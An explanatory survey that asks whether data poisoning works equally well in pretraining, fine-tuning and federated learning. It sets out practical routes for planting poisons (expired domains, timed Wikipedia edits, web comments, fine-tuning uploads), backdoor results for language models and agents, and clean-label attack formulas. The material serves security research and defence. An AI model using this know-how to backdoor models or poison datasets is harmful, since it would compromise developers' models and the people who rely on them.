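# Does data poisoning work equally well in training from scratch, fine-tuning and federated learning?

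## What are the three training regimes, and what counts as a successful poisoning?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. The added or altered examples are called poisons. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known case was a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after less than a day because it had learned offensive statements from users.

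Developers train models in three main regimes. They can train from scratch, starting from random numbers. They can fine-tune, which means continuing to train a model that has already learned from other data. Or they can use federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model while keeping their own data. The regimes overlap, and researchers measure an attack's success and the resources it requires in different units, so any comparison has to start with definitions.

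### Learning by gradient steps

A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixels and gives out a class, such as "cat". A language model takes in text and gives out a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It also computes the gradient, which lists for every weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

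w ← w − α ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w is the weights, b the batch, ℓ the loss on that batch, ∇ℓ the gradient and α the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The program repeats this step with batch after batch.

The update rule doesn't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, so each poisoned example contributes to the gradient and shifts the weights slightly towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Clean examples in the same batch or later ones can counteract this shift, but only if they bear on that behaviour. If the attacker ties the behaviour to an odd phrase that no clean example contains, clean examples do little to counteract it.

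### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns everything from one training set. For language models, this stage is called pretraining, and its scale is huge. The largest model that Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* had 13 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 260 billion tokens.

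Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than training from scratch, since the starting weights already encode a lot. Its several forms differ in which weights training can change.

Head-only fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The rest of the network stays frozen and acts as a feature extractor, turning each image into a list of numbers that the new last layer learns to sort into classes. Because the extractor doesn't change, an attacker with a copy of it can work out in advance what features a poisoned image will have. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) consider this threat realistic because most developers start from the same few public models. End-to-end fine-tuning can change every weight, so the features also change as the model learns from the poisoned images.

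LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune language models with fewer computing resources. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. If W is square with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The developer can save the added matrices as a small separate file, called an adapter, and share it.

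Papers do not always specify which form of fine-tuning they mean. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey mostly of image classifiers, uses "fine-tuning" to mean training only the model's head. In work on language models, the term normally means end-to-end training or LoRA. A finding that fine-tuning is easy to poison may therefore hold for one kind and provide little evidence about another.

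Language models also go through more than one round of fine-tuning. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, typically begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sample answers. Preference training may come next, for instance direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, may come after that. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) count each stage of a language model's training as a separate opportunity for an attacker.

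### Federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning with phones in mind, since people's photos and typed text are private and often too bulky to collect. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the change in weights to a central server, which combines the changes from different clients. Google's keyboard app Gboard learns to predict and correct words this way, and according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), the raw text stays on users' devices. Clients can also be institutions such as hospitals or banks. These are few and most take part in every round, whereas phones are numerous and each joins only occasionally.

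A round goes as follows. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each one trains it for a while on local data, using the gradient steps above, and returns its update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. The server then applies an aggregation rule. The simplest is plain averaging, here in the form that Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, give it:

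wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / m) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Here wₜ and wₜ₊₁ are the global model at the start and end of round t, m is the number of clients the server selected for the round, and Δ₁ to Δₘ are their updates. The server rate, η, sets how far the global model moves along the average update. When η = 1, the new global model is the average of the clients' models.

Published versions of the formula differ in how much weight they give an attacker. McMahan and colleagues weight each client in proportion to the number of examples it holds. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) divides by the total number of clients, including those not selected. With 10,000 clients and 100 selected, a server rate of 1 in that paper equals a rate of 0.01 in the formula above, so server rates from different papers may not be comparable.

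The formula also shows that federated learning dilutes a poison. If the server selects ten clients and η is 1, the update one client learned from poisoned data enters the global model at a tenth of its strength, mixed with nine others. A malicious client can get round this by sending a manipulated update, but this goes beyond data poisoning and is called model poisoning.

### Where the regimes overlap

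Training from scratch and fine-tuning differ in the weights they start from, while federated learning is defined by who holds the data, so it can start from either random or pretrained weights. In *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran federated learning both ways on four standard datasets. Starting from pretrained weights gave more accurate models, by up to 40%, and made the clients' updates more alike. They also noted that earlier evaluations of federated methods had usually started from random weights, though many real operators have public data to pretrain on. Google, for example, pretrained its production keyboard models on public web pages before training them on phones, which saved roughly 1,000 rounds of federated training, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023).

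| | One party holds the data | Many clients hold the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Training starts from random weights** | The language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters that Souly and colleagues pretrained | The SqueezeNet image classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained from random weights across simulated clients |
| **Training starts from pretrained weights** | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing assistant model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned | Gboard's production language models, which Google pretrained on web text and then trained on phones |

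Experiments labelled "federated" and "fine-tuned" can therefore differ both in whether updates are averaged and in whether the starting weights are random. If an attack does worse in the federated experiment, either difference may be the cause, and the results alone don't show which.

Some experiments fall between training from scratch and fine-tuning. For some of their tests, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and continued pretraining it with poisons mixed in, so the weights were no longer random when the poisoning began. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, point out that several older attacks on "transfer learning" (fine-tuning for a new task) had reused the pretraining images for the fine-tuning, so in effect the attacker poisoned only the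 last stretch of one long training run.

### What the attacker wants

Attackers' goals fall into three groups. One is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In the first well-known case, BadNets (2017), the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. A trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors with such triggers, and give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

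Targeted poisoning makes the model err on one chosen input and needs no trigger. Goldblum and colleagues cite Venomave, an attack that makes a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit spoken by a particular person. Often the attacker cannot choose the labels and has to use clean-label poisons, which look correctly labelled to a human inspector.

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's performance across ordinary inputs. In an early example, researchers trained the email filter SpamBayes on spam full of words from legitimate mail, and it began to mark legitimate mail as spam.

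The labels vary between papers. NIST calls untargeted attacks "availability poisoning," and some writers call backdoors "targeted" because the attacker chooses the outcome.

### How researchers measure success

The main measure of a backdoor's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. In a classifier study, researchers add the trigger to test images from other classes and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, shows whether ordinary testing would reveal the attack. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an ASR above 90% for adapters trained on 23 or more poisoned examples, with clean accuracy between 94.5% and 96.8% at every number of poisoned examples tested. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger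 accuracy, which shows whether the model still behaves normally on inputs containing something similar to the trigger.

A targeted attack aims at one input, which a trained model either gets wrong or doesn't, so researchers have to repeat the whole experiment to get a success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran most of their tests 100 times with randomly drawn targets. A 30% success rate then means that 30 of the 100 models misclassified their target, whereas for a backdoor it usually means that the trigger works on a single model 30% of the time.

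In untargeted poisoning, the attacker's goal is to lower clean accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, show that how easily a model can be poisoned depends on the attacker's goal. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the images, either by giving random images wrong labels or by planting a backdoor. At 20%, wrong labels cut the accuracy of a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) only from 94.75% to 94.0%, while the backdoor worked every time in the same kind of model. The study is small and used a single random seed, but the gap is far too wide for chance to explain.

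Persistence is how much of the planted behaviour remains after further training on clean data, and studies measure this differently too. Souly and colleagues followed a backdoor through at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count rounds of federated learning. They want the backdoor to last several rounds, but they consider an attack successful if it works well for even one. That is a reasonable standard for a security flaw, but it is lower than the one a pretraining attacker has to meet, because the backdoor must survive all the remaining training before release.

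### How researchers count the attacker's budget

Researchers usually measure how much poison an attack uses by the poison rate, the poisons' share of the training data. Rates from different papers may not be comparable, because authors use different denominators. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) counts clean-label poisons as a share of the target class alone, so with ten equal classes, a rate of 50% is 5% of the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues give rates as a share of tokens. Their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, whereas 15 poisons made up 2.7% in the LoRA experiments.

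The alternative is the poison count, the number of poisoned examples. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that the rate alone is no basis for comparison, because success rates varied with no consistent trend when they held the poison rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the count predicts the success of backdoors in language models much better than the rate does.

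In federated learning, the natural measure of an attack's size is the share of clients the attacker controls. A percentage that sounds modest can mean a huge number of clients. Some studies assume that a quarter of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, which has about a billion installations. In a federation of 20 hospitals, it would mean five hospitals. The share also affects how often the attacker can take part in training. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 clients at random each round, a malicious client takes part in about one round in twenty.

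So "equally well" is meaningful only once both the attacker's goal and the unit for measuring poison are fixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, allows 25 poisons among 2,500 images for head-only fine-tuning and 500 among 50,000 for training from scratch. The poisoning rate is 1% in both cases, but the attacker has twenty times as many poisons when the model is trained from scratch. Limiting that attacker to 25 poisons would equalise the counts but lower the rate to 0.05%. Converting a share of clients in federated learning into either a count or a rate requires knowing how many examples each client holds and how often the server selects it.

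## What must an attacker control in each regime?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves and then measure what the model learns, so they don't test whether an attacker could get the poisons in. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature assumes the attacker can, and asked how an outsider would do it with a real dataset.

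A pretraining attacker writes on the open web and needs no access to the developer's systems. A fine-tuning attacker has to get poisoned examples into a smaller and often private dataset. In federated learning, the attacker controls some of the participants, who receive the model.

A backdoor also needs its trigger to reach the model after deployment. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compares two kinds of trigger for AI agents. One is a rare string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is ordinary text that already occurs on the victim's machine, so the attacker needs no access once the model is in use.

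### Pretraining: writing where a crawler will look

Developers pretrain language models mostly on web pages that crawlers download automatically. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open OLMo 3 models. An attacker who can publish on the web therefore needs no access to the developer and very little knowledge. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add text to the corpus but doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the later training.

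Carlini and colleagues found two ways to get poisoned data into a training set. The first exploits image datasets such as LAION-400M, which consist of captions and the web addresses from which users must download the images. When an owner stops paying for a domain, someone else can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. In 2023, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose. To test whether such an attack would work, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-text model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

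An attacker can also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but datasets use periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with 18 months of editing records and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They made no edits, and their estimate ignores editing limits and IP bans, which they expect would keep a real attacker well below it.

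It is less clear what share of a training corpus these edits would reach. Souly and colleagues convert the 6.5% of Wikipedia into about 0.27% of Dolma, which implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of that corpus. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version, so the same edits would reach about 0.004% of documents. The first conversion is by tokens and the second by documents, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about sixty times. The number of poisoned articles is large either way. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so even a hundredth of the estimated 6.5% would be about 4,000 articles.

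Defenders have partly closed the first route. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed. The check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators have had time to revert bad edits. Neither hashes nor delays work for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators.

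In 2023, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison two of these datasets, and found none. People have since begun planting bad data deliberately, mostly in protest at AI companies' use of their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that serve junk to AI crawlers. Two trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, while the third, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from these tools, and one had reached FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset. One document is unlikely to affect a model, but it shows that output from these tools can get into pretraining data.

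Automated filters offer little protection against this kind of poison. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public code-filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The pipeline checks a document's format but doesn't test whether the code is correct.

### How much planted text reaches the training set

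Expired domains and Wikipedia cover only a small part of the web, so Graf and colleagues chose to study comment sections, which appear on many kinds of site. Their attacker is an ordinary web user with software that posts comments automatically. The attacker can't choose which pages the crawler visits and has no access to the developer's data, code or weights, but can run the filtering tools that some developers publish.

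Posting a comment doesn't guarantee that it ends up in a training set. To estimate how often it does, Graf and colleagues developed an analysis they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in their own copies of such pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. When they ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3, which strips out menus and other clutter, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

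The third probability comes from Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that scores quality. Together that is 5.5%, and removing duplicates made no difference. The whole chain is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of crawled pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, though an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section to achieve it.

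An attacker who wants a fixed number of poisons can skip pages without comments with almost no effort, so the more useful figure ignores the share of pages that have comments and counts only how many posted comments would survive, which is about 4%. Graf and colleagues aim for 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and conclude that the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. At the overall rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, but only about 6,300 of them would have comments.

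The real task may be harder than this estimate suggests. In a larger sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for defences against automated posting. They also tested only one developer's filters.

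The target of 250 is also doubtful. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, whereas a planted comment is a few dozen words in the middle of someone else's page. Graf and colleagues trained models on comment-style poisons that favoured one company or product over a rival, and measured the poisons as a share of tokens. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a poison rate of 0.001% increased how often the model preferred the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 63.7% of test pairs, though later fine-tuning removed most of the shift. At that model's training length, 0.001% is roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length they planted. An attacker would have to post around 250,000 comments to get that many through the filters.

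An attacker gains little by polishing the planted comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise them over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but they didn't survive significantly more often. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, not much more than of the pages with planted ones. This makes sense if filtering depends mostly on the page around the comment.

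How an attacker's text gets onto web pages matters more than how many pages carry it. Advertisements put outsiders' text on a great many pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl. Scripts load the ads after the page opens, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

As a defence, developers could strip out comments before training or treat pages with open comment forms as riskier. Some already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which also removes many poisons. Rewriting works much better against backdoors with odd triggers than against propaganda. In Graf and colleagues' test, it left gibberish intact in only 1.2% of documents and a backdoor's trigger in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

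### Fine-tuning: getting into a smaller dataset

Fine-tuning data often comes from people the developer has chosen, so an attacker usually needs some connection to the developer or its suppliers. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write the examples, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of poisoning the web.

An attacker can also plant data in sources that users contribute to. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) note that companies tune models on crowd-sourced data and on content from their users, and that others use public collections of chatbot conversations. Zhao, Hu and Liu estimate that planting data costs no more than $100, but they don't estimate how much of it a developer would keep.

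Hu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe", so they attack pretraining instead. Both premises are assumptions made to set up an experiment. These studies offer nothing comparable to HALFLIFE for fine-tuning data, so the claim that access is harder rests mainly on the data being private and on developers selecting it more carefully.

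Commercial fine-tuning services provide a third route. A customer uploads a file of examples and the provider trains a model on it, so the customer controls the whole dataset. The attacker may be someone who has tampered with the customer's file, or the customer, in which case the victims are the people who later use the model. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to plant backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo. The provider can inspect the upload, but in these experiments it still trained on the poisoned examples.

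Fine-tuning sets are much more practical to inspect than pretraining sets because they are smaller. The LoRA experiments described earlier, for example, used only about 560 training examples, which one person could read in a day. That person would probably notice an answer that complies with a dangerous request, or a photograph of a dog labelled "fish".

This is why attacks on curated image datasets often use clean-label poisons. In head-only fine-tuning, the attacker can alter an image slightly so that it still matches its label to a person, but the frozen network computes features close to the target image's. The new last layer then learns to give the target the wrong label. To find the alteration, the attacker needs the pretrained weights, which are often public, or a close substitute.

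An attacker who doesn't need to hide the poisons from a human reader can make them without access to the model's weights. Souly and colleagues made their fine-tuning poisons by pairing requests containing the trigger with harmful answers, without computing anything from the model. What the attacker must know therefore depends on whether the poisons must be disguised, as well as on the regime. With or without a disguise, the attacker prepares the poisons before the training run and can't adjust them during it.

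An attacker can also avoid the fine-tuning data altogether by publishing a poisoned pretrained model, often called a checkpoint, for others to fine-tune. In a presentation on NIST's classification of attacks, Apostol Vassilev lists control of a model separately from control of a training set. The publisher of a checkpoint has both until release, and can choose how many poisons to use and when. After that, the attacker depends on victims downloading the model and cannot control what they do with it. The victims can inspect the weights and test the model's behaviour, but they may never see its training data. Graf and colleagues cite *BadPre* (2021) as evidence that backdoors in pretrained language models can carry over to the tasks that others train them for. How much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning varies widely.

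### Federated learning: taking over a participant

An attacker in federated learning must control real participants. However, an attacker inside a client can watch the global model change from round to round, which an outsider who poisons web pages cannot do, and can train on data that nobody else will inspect.

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify these attackers, for untargeted poisoning, by three properties:

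- **Access.** A data poisoner changes the data on a device and lets the official software compute the update. A model poisoner breaks into the device and sends whatever update it likes.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker either can see the global model's weights and outputs or can't.
- **Timing.** An offline attacker poisons once, before training starts. An online attacker keeps adapting the attack during training.

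Two options for each property give eight combinations, of which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two practical. Two others are contradictory because they involve model poisoning without knowledge of the model, yet anyone who can rewrite a device's updates can also read the model on it. They dismiss three more, which combine knowledge of the model with data poisoning or a single offline attack, because seeing the model requires breaking into devices, and an attacker who has done that can use online model poisoning, which is stronger. The remaining combination is online data poisoning without knowledge of the model, where the attacker has no information with which to adapt the attack.

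This leaves offline data poisoning without knowledge of the model, and online model poisoning with that knowledge. The argument depends on attackers always choosing the most damaging method available. That assumption is reasonable for untargeted attacks, but an attacker planting a backdoor might prefer to send updates the official software has computed, if those are harder to detect.

The two practical attackers can also control different numbers of clients. On large networks of phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, because breaking into devices is much harder than changing the data on them. For Gboard, those limits are a million and 100,000 phones, while controlling 25% of clients would take 250 million.

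The limits are so low because compromising phones is expensive and difficult. Phones cost about $25 each, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million and buying 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. To hijack other people's phones, an attacker must find unpatched security flaws and evade antivirus software and Android's own checks. The attacker also needs engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that people with such resources could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients more easily, but would probably also control the server and have no need to poison anything.

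*XFED* (2026) is more pessimistic. It accepts that fake clients, which an attacker registers without owning real devices, may fail the server's identity checks. But it cites real cases of malware spreading silently, and considers malware a realistic way to compromise a significant proportion of clients. Each infected client in its attack works alone, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate them. Large malware outbreaks make the 0.01% limit look less secure, though they don't show that anyone has used one to poison a federated model.

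Federations of hospitals or banks have at most about a hundred members, so one malicious member would have far more influence than one phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues still think model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

In federated learning across phones, random client selection limits how often an attacker can take part. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, criticise experiments in which a fixed number of malicious clients joins every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. The chance that a particular client is picked in five given consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

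That last example somewhat understates the attacker's chances, because the server doesn't have to pick the same malicious client each time. If ten of the hundred clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in about two-thirds of rounds, and the chance of this happening five rounds in a row is about 13%. Chen and colleagues' broader point still holds, because an attacker with 0.01% of the clients will have none selected in most rounds unless the server selects thousands at a time.

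The server can't check the clients' data, but it may be able to check their updates if the platform doesn't use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy, but it also prevents the server from finding out who sent a suspicious update. Attack papers often assume that it is in use. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that five don't offer it, so their operators could look for unusually large updates. But only two of the nine list an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients, and most rely on simple averaging.

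Finally, the attacker doesn't have to control a client at all. Zhao, Hu and Liu consider a federation in which the server and every client are honest, but some clients train on public data that an attacker has poisoned. This attacker is in much the same position as a pretraining attacker, unable to see the model or choose when to act. The server can't simply exclude a few bad participants, because the poison may be spread thinly across many honest ones.

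The table sets out what each kind of attacker needs and what the defender can see.

| Route | What the attacker touches | What the attacker must know | How often the attacker can act | What the defender can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pretraining on web data** | Comment sections, wiki articles, expired domains | Which public sources feed the dataset; nothing about the model | Before each crawl, snapshot or download, with no view of the training | Every document in principle, but far too many to read |
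| **Fine-tuning data** | Examples from contractors, users or public collections, or a file for upload | The pretrained weights for clean-label image poisons; nothing about the weights for a simple backdoor | Before the training run | Every example, often by hand |
| **Poisoned checkpoint** | All of the model's training up to release | Which kinds of model others are likely to download | Once, before publication | The weights and the model's behaviour, but often not the original data |
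| **Federated data poisoning** | The data on perhaps 0.1% of phones | Nothing about the current model | Once, before training; the poison enters whenever the server selects an affected phone | Clients' updates, unless secure aggregation hides them; never their data |
| **Federated model poisoning** | The software on perhaps 0.01% of phones | The current global model, which selected clients receive | In every round that includes a malicious phone | Clients' updates, unless secure aggregation hides them; never their data |

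## Is an image classifier easier to poison when it is fine-tuned than when it is trained from scratch?

Researchers often treat it as a rule that fine-tuned image classifiers are easier to poison. The rule goes back to 2018 experiments in which one altered photograph was enough to make a fine-tuned model misclassify another photograph of the attacker's choice. The attacker in those experiments knew the pretrained network exactly and had to leave all the labels correct, and both conditions affect the comparison with training from scratch. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2022 and comes from networks that are small by today's standards.

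### Feature collision

The 2018 attack is called feature collision, and it comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a target image t, such as a photo of a fish that the finished model should call a dog, and a base image b, an ordinary photo of a dog. The attacker then searches for a poison p:

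p = argminₓ ( ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖² )

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes for image x just before its last layer. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's. The second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the base image's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting poison image looks like a dog but has almost the same features as the fish.

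Suppose the network computes only two features. Typical dogs lie near (−2, 0) and typical fish near (2, 0), and the last layer calls an image a fish if its first feature is positive. The target is a slightly unusual fish at (1, 3), and the attacker makes a dog photo with features (1.1, 2.9). To fit the label "dog" on that photo, training has to tilt the boundary between the classes. The new rule might be "fish if the first feature minus half the second is positive", which turns the boundary by about 27 degrees. The poisoned photo now scores 1.1 − 1.45 = −0.35, so the model correctly calls it a dog. Typical fish still score 2 and typical dogs −2. But the target scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model calls it a dog too, although it was never in the training data.

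Shafahi and colleagues tried this with head-only fine-tuning of InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, on 1,800 photos of dogs and fish plus a single poisoned image. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and it worked every time. The model's median confidence in the wrong answers was 99.6%, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

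Shafahi and colleagues point out that their 100% success rate is not typical of head-only fine-tuning. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison.

A single poisoned image failed when every layer could change. The test started with a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the same images plus a poisoned frog, with an airplane as the target. Before this further training, the frog's features overlapped with the target's. Afterwards, the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, the target's were still among those of other airplanes, and the boundary between the classes had barely moved. In the two-feature example, this is like moving the poison from (1.1, 2.9) to somewhere near (−2, 0) and leaving the boundary alone. The poison exploits flaws in how the early layers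 process images, and training on the poison with its correct label repairs those flaws.

To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons made from different base images, and overlaid a faint copy of the target on each one. The network couldn't easily separate the target from all of these images, so training moved the target's features into the wrong class. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. With airplanes as targets and frogs as poisons, it worked 53% of the time on random airplanes and 70% on those the model had classified with the least confidence.

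Both experiments started from pretrained weights, so their results compare head-only with end-to-end fine-tuning, although people sometimes cite them as a comparison of fine-tuning with training from scratch. The experiments also used different networks and datasets.

### Attacks built for training from scratch

A model trained from scratch has no existing features for the attacker to copy. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) found that feature-collision poisons did not work on such models at any poison rate tested.

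Their own attack, MetaPoison, simulates a little of the victim's training. Starting from some weights w₀, the attacker takes two ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons:

w₁ = w₀ − α ∇ℓ(w₀; data with poisons)
w₂ = w₁ − α ∇ℓ(w₁; data with poisons)

The attacker then checks how close the model with weights w₂ is to giving the target the wrong label, and adjusts the poisons' pixels to bring it closer. The attacker can't know which random weights the victim will start from, so MetaPoison averages over 24 networks at different stages of training and restarts each one with fresh random weights when it finishes training.

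Huang and colleagues provide one of the cleanest comparisons because they tested this attack on both fine-tuning and training from scratch with the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In end-to-end fine-tuning, about 25 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate. In training from scratch, 500 poisoned images, about twenty times as many, succeeded only 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Part of this gap arises because the attacker in the fine-tuning test had the exact weights from which the victim started.

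MetaPoison is also slow. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed a faster attack called gradient matching. If the attacker could put the target image into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the weights towards the mistake at every step. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The attack does this by adjusting the poisons' pixels to minimise

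B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

where gₜ is the gradient for the target with the wrong label and gₚ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. B is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The gradients cover every layer of the network, so the attack doesn't rely on the features staying where they were.

The attacker computes all this on a single network trained on clean data, so the alignment has to carry over to a victim network with different random weights. It did in Geiping and colleagues' tests, where the poisoned model's training gradient stayed aligned with the attacker's throughout training. In ordinary training on clean data, the gradient pointed the other way.

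With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained from scratch. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. Feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time against a six-layer network when larger pixel changes were allowed, so it can work from scratch, at least on shallow networks. Gradient matching also works on ImageNet, which has more than a million photos. Poisoning 0.05% of them, without changing any colour value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, compromised a ResNet-18 trained from scratch 80% of the time.

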